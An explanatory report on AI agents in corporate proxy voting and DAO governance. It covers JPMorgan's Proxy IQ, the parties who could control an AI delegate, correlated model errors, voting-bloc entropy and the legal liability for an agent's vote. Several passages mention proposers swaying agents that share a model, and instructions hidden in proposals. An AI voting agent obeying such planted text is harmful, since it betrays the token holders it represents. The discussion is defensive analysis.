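An internal JPMorgan memo, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, describes Proxy IQ as an AI-powered tool that analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (2026) adds that the tool manages the votes and gives portfolio managers recommendations. Erdoes (2026), who runs the bank's asset and wealth management business, wrote in *Letter to Shareholders* that JPMorgan began the switch to Proxy IQ in the first quarter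 of 2026 and completed it on April 1.

Erdoes linked the system to more than $7 trillion in client assets, but much of that money carries no shareholder votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) puts the firm's managed assets at $4.3 trillion, including bonds and cash. Its equity category held about $1.28 trillion worldwide, while Proxy IQ covers only US votes. Some of the firm's mixed funds may also hold shares.

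### Who decides JPMorgan's votes

JPMorgan's documents describe a larger role for people than some early accounts did, which implied that software would choose the votes. Torrenzano (2026), for example, wrote in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that the firm would rely solely on an AI-driven platform.

Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), a committee in each region, drawn from the investment, legal, compliance and risk departments, approves the voting principles every year. Some principles prescribe a vote, which staff can override if they document their reasons. Others, including those on executive pay, call for case-by-case judgment. Outside services still transmit the votes and decide some of them, for example when JPMorgan has a conflict of interest or when only certain index funds hold the shares.

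Portfolio managers can also vote differently from one another. In 2025 some supported Goldman Sachs's executive pay because they thought its chief operating officer might leave, while others opposed it because of a large grant to the chief executive. JPMorgan recorded split votes on 2,198 of 100,672 proposals that year, or about 2 percent.

This freedom to disagree is a safeguard, but its value depends on what the managers read. JPMorgan uses AI to assess filings, collect data and summarize research. If a summary leaves out a director's business ties to the company, every manager who relies on it may miss them.

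Little is known about how Proxy IQ affected votes in its first season. JPMorgan's stewardship report covers 2025, when the firm opposed management about 10.5 percent of the time worldwide. By then, its teams had already stopped seeing the advisers' recommendations but could still use the advisers' research. JPMorgan publishes its funds' voting records, so researchers could compare its US votes in 2024, 2025 and 2026 to estimate the effect of each change.

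There is no evidence that ISS lost influence across the wider market. The gap for directors it opposed was 13.3 points in 2025, only slightly more than in 2026, and *Staying Alive* concludes that the effect of ISS's advice on results often grew. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) nevertheless describes voting influence as more fragmented. Both can be true, because one manager's departure would hardly change a market-wide average.

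Torrenzano argued that JPMorgan might be replacing the old gatekeepers with itself. JPMorgan now controls more of the process, from the research to the vote. But the bank already held those votes, and Proxy IQ does not advise its competitors, whereas ISS advises many investors. The danger he describes would be greater if JPMorgan sold the system to other fund managers, or if they all built similar systems on the same base model.

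### Five places to control an AI delegate

A DAO's AI delegate usually depends on more outside parties than a bank's internal system does. Outside parties in five roles could change its votes, although one company may fill several of these roles.

| Who | What they could change | Who would notice | Could token holders leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model supplier | The judgment of every agent that uses the model | An operator who reruns old proposals after an update | They can change delegates, but the new one may use the same model |
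| Prompt author | What the agent favors | Any reader, if the prompt is public | Yes, if another delegate suits them |
| Data source | Which facts the agent sees | Somebody who compares its inputs with the originals | Only to an agent with other sources |
| Host | Which program runs, and when | Users can see an outage, but need technical proof to detect a swapped program | Yes, if the operator can move the agent or they can redelegate |
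| Key holder | The vote itself, whatever the model chose | Anyone who compares the agent's published decision with the recorded vote | Yes, for later proposals |

The company that supplies the base model can affect more votes than anyone else, though it may know little about them. It updates the model for millions of customers and probably has no view on a particular grant in Arbitrum. But if an update makes the model more agreeable in general, agents that use it could become more willing to approve spending. An operator who can't keep the old version has to accept the change or find another supplier.

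Whoever writes the prompt can influence votes more precisely. Hall changed how often his imitation of Proxy IQ agreed with ISS by slightly rewording its instructions, so an operator who wanted more grants approved would not need to change the model. If the prompt is public, delegators can see such an edit, but they need an experiment to measure its effect.

Data sources are easy to overlook because they don't vote. In NEAR's plan, the delegate agent would have relied on the dashboard's evaluations, and anyone could have copied the agent with different voting criteria. Holders could then have switched among a dozen agents and still been exposed to the same dashboard's mistakes.

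The host of an AI delegate can change a result by taking the delegate offline, without altering any votes. Suppose a proposal needs a quorum of 3 million votes and would get 3.1 million, including 150,000 from the delegate. If the delegate stays offline until voting closes, the proposal misses its quorum by 50,000. The outage might look like an ordinary technical fault, and no one would become suspicious until there had been several well-timed outages.

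The key holder can ignore the other four. A company can limit or cancel a password, but Algithami points out that a signing key works for whoever has it. Operators can split signing power so that several people must cooperate. This protects against one thief or one dishonest employee, but not against an operator who appoints all the signers.

The right to withdraw a delegation protects holders only if they notice a problem in time, which in Compound means before voting opens. A dishonest operator could therefore behave well for a year, then misuse the votes once on a proposal large enough to justify losing every delegator.

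### Capture and coincidence

Agents can vote the same way because one party controls them or because they reason alike. Both cases produce the same vote count, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

Deliberate capture is likely to be selective, because someone who controls an agent has no reason to interfere with routine proposals, and leaving them alone keeps the agent's record looking normal. Suppose an agent usually rejects one grant request in five but has approved all 20 from one team. If that team's requests were no better than average, this would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The team may write better proposals, so an investigator would run the same requests on other models with the same prompt and check who had access to the agent's instructions.

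Unplanned agreement among agents should appear across many proposals, including ones where nobody gains from it. Event Horizon attributed such agreement to its models after finding that different prompts barely changed the agents' reasoning. There may have been no corrupt operator whose removal would have fixed the problem.

A proposer can still exploit agents that share a model, because a paragraph that sways one may sway them all. The proposer doesn't need access to the model, the prompts or the keys.

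High agreement among agents is weak evidence of either problem by itself, since most proposals pass easily and the agents' owners may agree too. An analyst therefore has to compare the agents' votes on contested proposals with what their owners say they want.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A DAO might try to avoid shared errors by using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that works, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time.

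Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), found that different models often gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer.

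The 60 percent figure doesn't carry over directly to a DAO, because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no proposal always give the same answer. A DAO needs to know whether the models fail on the same proposals, and a general-knowledge test can't establish that for treasury grants. Labs have also replaced many of the models in these studies, though the newer ones are not necessarily more varied. In the 2026 version of Park and colleagues' digital-twin study, the newer model made fewer mistakes about people but also made them look more alike.

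Shared failures limit how much more accurate a panel can be than a single model, as with Cybergov's three models. If every model misjudges the same 5 percent of proposals, the majority will be wrong on at least those proposals, however many models the DAO adds.

### Voting-bloc entropy

Counting delegates doesn't show how many independent decisions went into a vote. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a better measure in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*. It groups voters with closely aligned interests into blocs, then measures how evenly voting power is spread among the blocs. Analysts can't observe interests directly, so they may have to infer them from voting records.

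The min-entropy version depends only on the largest bloc. If that bloc has a share p of the voting power, then

min-entropy = −log₂(p).

If a DAO has 100 equal voters who all decide independently, the largest bloc is a single voter with 1 percent of the power, and the min-entropy is −log₂(0.01), or 6.64 bits. If 70 of them always vote alike, the largest bloc has 70 percent of the power, and the min-entropy falls to −log₂(0.7), or 0.51 bits. Raising 2 to the number of bits gives the number of equal blocs that would produce the same score. That number falls from 100 to about 1.4, although the DAO still has 100 voters.

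This version ignores how the other 30 voters behave, because 70 percent can win any majority vote without them. Shannon entropy, which takes every bloc into account, would give 2.35 bits, or about five equal blocs. That describes the whole membership reasonably well, but it could reassure members of a DAO in which one bloc decides everything.

The same formula shows how JPMorgan's departure might affect the concentration of votes. Suppose five fund managers each hold 10 percent of a company and always vote as ISS recommends. Their bloc has half the votes, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. If one of them starts deciding independently, the largest bloc shrinks to 40 percent and the min-entropy rises to 1.32 bits. If all five then adopt AI systems that always vote alike, the min-entropy returns to 1 bit, even though none of them uses an outside adviser anymore.

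Voting power in DAOs is already concentrated. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues examined, the largest delegate held about 42 percent of delegated voting power.

| Distribution of votes | Largest bloc | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal, independent voters | 1% | 6.64 bits |
| Agents spread equally over three models, with all agents on a model voting alike | 33.3% | 1.58 bits |
| Median DAO in October 2026, if no delegates vote as a bloc | 42% | 1.25 bits |
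| Agents on several models, half of them on one model and voting alike | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 100 equal voters, 70 of whom vote alike | 70% | 0.51 bits |

Three equally popular models would spread power more widely than the median DAO does now, even if agents on the same model never disagreed. Buterin's complaint that the available models are "more like three" is therefore less alarming for DAOs than it sounds. Agents would concentrate power more than today's delegates do only if one bloc held more than 42 percent of the voting power.

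That comparison favors the agents because it assumes they hold all the votes and have replaced the large delegates. If the 42 percent delegate kept its votes and agents with another 15 percent always sided with it because they used the same model, the bloc would have 57 percent and the min-entropy would fall to 0.81 bits. Human delegates are also easier to question. Holders can ask them on the forum why they voted for a grant, while a model supplier may not know that its software voted.

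The result also depends on how similar two voters must be to count as one bloc. When Colebrander and Nave required 80 percent similarity in Arbitrum, their largest group held 8.5 percent of the delegated tokens, which would give a score of 3.56 bits. A higher threshold would produce smaller groups and a higher score. An analyst should report scores at several thresholds and a separate score for contested votes, because almost all voters look alike on proposals that pass unanimously.

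### Caps and the problem of identifying agents

The most direct response to a large AI delegate is to limit its votes. Arbitrum did this when it cut Event Horizon's delegation to 100,000 ARB. The limit worked because the tokens belonged to the DAO, which knew where they were and could take them back.

A cap on votes delegated by ordinary holders is much easier to avoid. Suppose a DAO allows each AI delegate 100,000 votes and an operator wants to control 7 million. He could set up 70 delegates with different names, all running the same prompt. He could also present himself as a human delegate, ask the model how to vote and cast the vote himself. Checking who signed the transaction would not reveal that a model had made the choice.

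A blockchain address doesn't reveal whether a person or a program is behind it. Xia and colleagues review proposed standards for identifying agents, including ERC-8004, which would create registries of agents' identities and reputations, and ERC-8126, under which agents would register themselves. Of 13 standards aimed directly at AI agents, only two had reached final status. Even a finished registry would depend on operators to disclose their agents, and a cap on votes gives them a reason not to. Dishonest operators would collect the votes that honest ones had to turn away to stay within the limit.

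If the cap applied to every delegate, the DAO would not have to tell humans from programs, but it would still have to know which addresses belong to the same person. Under a 10 percent cap, the largest delegate in the median DAO would lose about three quarters of its votes. Unless the holders behind those votes chose other delegates, many DAOs might struggle to reach their quorums.

A cap is therefore most useful for tokens that a DAO lends from its own treasury. For other delegations, it may keep a careless operator from growing too large, but it won't stop a determined attacker.

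### Variety, open weights and disclosure

A DAO could instead require that no model decide more than, say, 30 percent of the votes. This addresses shared errors more directly than a limit on each agent. But the DAO would have to verify which model each agent used, and an operator who calls a commercial model over the internet may have no way to prove which one it used. Two products with different names may also be built on the same model.

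Counting suppliers is a poor test of variety because the best models make similar mistakes even when they come from different suppliers. A DAO could test candidate models on past proposals that later turned out badly and choose a set that rarely fails on the same ones. It would still need to set a minimum level of accuracy, because a model can look independent just by being wrong often. More unusual models might also be easier to attack, as some of the small downloadable models were in the tests of planted instructions.

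Open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download, weaken the supplier's control. An operator can keep running a version after the supplier replaces it, and a skeptic can rerun a past vote on the same version. If the agent's prompt and inputs are also public, holders can copy the whole agent to another host. But open weights don't fix a biased prompt or supply a missing document, and the agents will still lack variety if every operator downloads the same popular model. Open weights also let a proposer test proposals on an exact copy of the model before submitting them.

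Disclosure is the easiest measure to adopt. The operator of an AI delegate could disclose its model and version, its prompt, its sources, its host and who controls its keys, and announce changes before they take effect. Some operators would lie, but delegators would have specific claims to check and a reason to leave if any proved false. If proposers could exploit the prompt, the operator might keep it private until after each vote and publish a hash beforehand so that others could later verify that it hadn't been altered.

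The DAO could then add up the votes behind each model, host and data source, as well as behind each delegate. If it found that ten AI delegates using the same model together held 55 percent of the voting power, it could require a human review of any spending proposal that passed only because of their votes.

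## Who answers for an agent's vote: Ooki DAO, Lido DAO and Delaware's proposal

If the operator of an AI delegate disclosed who supplies its model, writes its prompt and holds its keys, anyone harmed by its votes would know whom they might sue, but they would still need legal grounds to hold that person or company responsible. No US court appears to have ruled on an AI agent's vote in a DAO. However, federal judges in California have considered who may be legally responsible for two DAOs, Ooki and Lido, and Delaware has drafted a law for companies managed by AI agents.

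### What the law means by an agent

In law, an agent is someone whom another person, the principal, authorizes to act for them. The agent must follow the principal's instructions, take reasonable care and put the principal's interests first, and the agent's acts can bind the principal. Suppose a collector authorizes a friend to bid up to $5,000 for her at an auction. If he wins a painting for $4,800, she has to pay. If he wins it for $8,000, she may still owe the auction house the full price if she led it to believe he could bid freely. She can usually recover the difference from him.

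An AI agent can't take the friend's place because software is not ordinarily a legal person. It owns nothing, and nobody can sue it. US law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a court would look for the person or company responsible for the vote. That could be the token holder, the operator, the model supplier or the DAO itself, in which case the DAO's members may have to pay.

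### Ooki DAO: a judgment against an absent defendant

The company bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it handed control of the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such trading in the United States, said the company's founders had promoted the move as a way to make the business "enforcement-proof" (CFTC, 2022).

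In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, and sued Ooki DAO. In the settlement order, the CFTC described the DAO as an unincorporated association of people who vote their tokens to govern the software, and held the founders responsible partly because they had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that this approach had no legal authority behind it. The law firm Paul Hastings points out that the order was a negotiated settlement, not a court's decision, and that it found only the founders personally liable.

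The DAO had no address where the regulator could deliver the complaint, so the regulator posted it in the help chat and forum on the DAO's website. Judge William Orrick accepted this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), after also having the regulator serve Bean and Kistner. He first considered whether the DAO could be sued, and concluded that the regulator had sufficiently alleged that the DAO was an unincorporated association. In California, that is a group that people join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose.

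Orrick said the common purpose was governing the DAO. He wrote that holders who never vote still seemed to belong to the DAO, because he found no reason in the complaint to hold a token other than the ability to vote. He added in a footnote that, on the regulator's theory, even holders who had given away their voting rights were part of the DAO. That reasoning would include people who delegate their votes to an AI. But Orrick was deciding only whether the DAO had received proper notice of the lawsuit, and he expressly left liability for later. The law firm Kramer Levin doubts that he meant to define membership for liability purposes.

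Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests that this was because anyone who did so would have revealed a connection to it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge Orrick therefore assumed that the CFTC's well-pleaded allegations were true and held the DAO liable as an association. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and granted the request to have the website taken down. According to the CFTC (2023), the judgment also permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration. The DAO was the only defendant, so the judgment did not order any individual holder to pay.

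### Lido DAO: who might be a partner

Lido DAO runs a service that pools customers' ether and earns rewards for helping to operate Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens in spring 2023, sold them at a loss in June and sued that December. He argued that the DAO should have registered the tokens as securities, and that four investment firms shared its liability as partners.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss and let most of the case continue. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support the claim, so Chhabria did not find anyone liable.

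A company that appeared on the DAO's side argued that Lido was autonomous software and not something anyone could sue. Chhabria replied that the complaint described "an entity run by people", with votes, a treasury and more than 70 employees. Lawyers could try the same argument for a DAO in which AI agents do all the voting, like the one *QOC DAO* envisages. They would still have to account for whoever launched the software, and Chhabria noted that the complaint said Lido's founders had launched it.

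In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. A creditor can normally collect a partnership's entire debt from any general partner, who can then ask the others to contribute. According to the National Law Review, a partnership is an unincorporated association with a profit motive, which a book club or a neighborhood association lacks.

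Chhabria found enough in the complaint to treat three of the investors as possible partners. Paradigm had allegedly guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for a proposal to sell it more. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint showed little more than that it had bought tokens and that Lido had called it a strategic partner.

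He did not decide who all the partners were. Later evidence might show that only the founders were partners, or that everyone who had voted or held a token was. Samuels claimed only that the partners were holders who could "meaningfully participate" in the business. His claim was narrower than the one another California federal court had allowed to proceed in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case about the software behind Ooki DAO. No later ruling in the Lido case appears to have settled the question, and *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that Samuels's case may still fail.

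The three descriptions of membership give different answers for a small holder. None of them is a settled rule of liability.

| Who belongs to the DAO | Small holder who never votes | Small holder whose AI agent votes | Large investor active in governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who vote their tokens (the regulator's settlement with Ooki's founders) | No | Probably | Yes |
| Everyone who holds a token (Orrick's order on notice) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
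| Holders who can meaningfully participate (Samuels's claim) | No | Probably not | Yes |

### A payment its owner never read about

Suppose a holder owns 200 of a DAO's 10 million tokens, worth $5 each, and has a personal agent that votes on her behalf. The agent votes for a payment under a proposal she never read. The payment turns out to be unlawful, and a court orders the DAO to pay $500,000 in damages.

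Her ignorance probably wouldn't be much of a defense. She set up the agent so that she wouldn't have to read proposals, and if the law treats the agent as her tool, its vote counts as hers. Her defense would be stronger if she had told the agent to reject payments of this kind. But outsiders can't see her instructions, so those instructions might help her more in a claim against the operator than in a dispute with whoever the payment harmed.

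If a court counted her as a general partner, the injured party could in principle demand the full $500,000 from her, 500 times the value of her tokens. She would be liable because she belonged to the partnership, even though her vote had almost no effect on the result. A claim that she personally caused the loss would be much weaker because her vote had so little effect. In practice, a plaintiff would probably pursue large investors first, since they have more money and are easier to find. On Samuels's theory she would not be a partner at all, because she has 0.002 percent of the votes.

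The operator is a more natural defendant. Unlike its software, it is a person or a company, so it can legally be her agent and owe her loyalty and care. Whether it does would depend on the service it offered and on its contract with her, which might also limit its liability. She would have a good argument if it ignored her instructions or, like Event Horizon, changed what it used the votes for without asking. Outsiders might also argue that an operator with millions of delegated votes is a partner because it helps to run the DAO. But partners are co-owners, and an operator may not own any tokens. Neither California case decided whether a delegate without tokens can be a partner.

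A claim against the model supplier would be the hardest to win. The supplier sells a general-purpose model and may not know the DAO exists. The holder would have to show that a fault in the model caused the vote, rather than the prompt, a missing document or an instruction the proposer had hidden in the proposal. She would also have to show that the supplier owed her a duty. Records like Cybergov's could help a court work out what went wrong, but not who owed a duty to whom.

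Both California cases concerned an unregistered business or token, not a single payment. They leave open whether a vote cast by software makes the software's owner a member, whether the owner's knowledge matters, and how the owner, operator and supplier would divide the loss.

### Delaware's plan for companies that AI agents manage

According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an ordinary limited liability company, because the existing rules assume human involvement. By June 2026 the state had a draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. An AIC could own property, make contracts and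 be sued in its own name. It could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test within it could last up to 24 months.

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. Under the company-law part of the bill, the member could be a person or a Delaware company, but only Delaware organizations could apply to the sandbox. The member would have to supply enough cash to cover the AIC's business and a minimum set by the secretary of state, and add more when needed. The draft gives no figure for the minimum.

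The member would not owe the AIC's debts simply because it owned the AIC. It would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of the law, or if it let the AIC do business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. It could also be liable for what the agent did while the AIC had too little capital.

The draft may protect members less than it appears to. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC with $150,000 in assets loses a lawsuit for $500,000. The member doesn't owe the $500,000, but the draft also requires the member to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities plus the minimum, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, that rule requires the member to pay in just over $450,000. A court would have to reconcile the two rules.

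Because it is hard to prove what a program knew or intended, the draft would have courts presume that the agent and the AIC knew any fact the agent had stored or could derive from its training. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. An AIC therefore couldn't easily escape a claim by arguing that software has no intentions.

The agent would have to document each action in a signed record, and the member would have to keep the test's business records for at least two years after it ended. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance against liability connected with the member's role but doesn't require it to.

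Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who its member was, its registration number and the liability protection. It would also have to say when the test would end and where to complain, and state that Delaware did not endorse it and that any dispute would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. The required disclosures do not include the base model, the prompt or the amount of capital, although the committee running the sandbox could demand more.

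### Could a DAO use it?

A DAO with thousands of token holders could not become an AIC, because an AIC has only one member. The DAO could set up a Delaware company to be that member, but it would still need a legal form of its own. Without one, its token holders could still face partnership claims.

An AI delegate for small holders would not fit the draft well either. The draft lets an AIC test its service only with organizations, which it defines to exclude individuals, so an operator couldn't use an AIC to offer personal agents to ordinary token holders during the trial. An AIC might serve funds and companies that hold tokens, though it is unclear whether voting would count as a transaction with the other voters.

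The plan better suits an AI contractor that a DAO hires, for example, to screen proposals or run a small grant program. The draft's list of organizations includes associations and partnerships, so a DAO could probably be a customer. If the contractor paid the wrong team, the DAO could sue a company that had set aside some money and kept a record of what the agent did.

### Objections and current status

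In *Fortune*, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the plan, argue that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give injured people an entity to bring claims against (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). They expect a ban to push the activity offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the program and Nay founded the company building it.

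James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on October 26, 2026 to request documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he worried the plan could shield owners and investors from liability for harm, and that he raised the possibility of a federal law restricting state AI initiatives. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered the liability protection too generous and poorly justified. Delaware stands to collect fees from the new companies, and corporate taxes and fees already supply about a third of the state's revenue.

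Supporters reply that the protection would be limited to the sandbox, that criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply, and that officials could shut an AIC down. This answers the fear of complete immunity, but not Baker's complaint that nobody has shown why owners need the protection. An ordinary company already limits its owners' liability, so the strongest argument for the AIC is its capital and record-keeping rules, and a state could require those without offering new liability protection.

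Public oversight would be limited too. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that many records submitted to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report, but outsiders could not use public-records requests to check it against the exempt records.

Meyer's office said it was reviewing Comer's letter. As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the legislature, and TechSpot cites local reporting that it was likely to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill includes a tax on AICs, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass.
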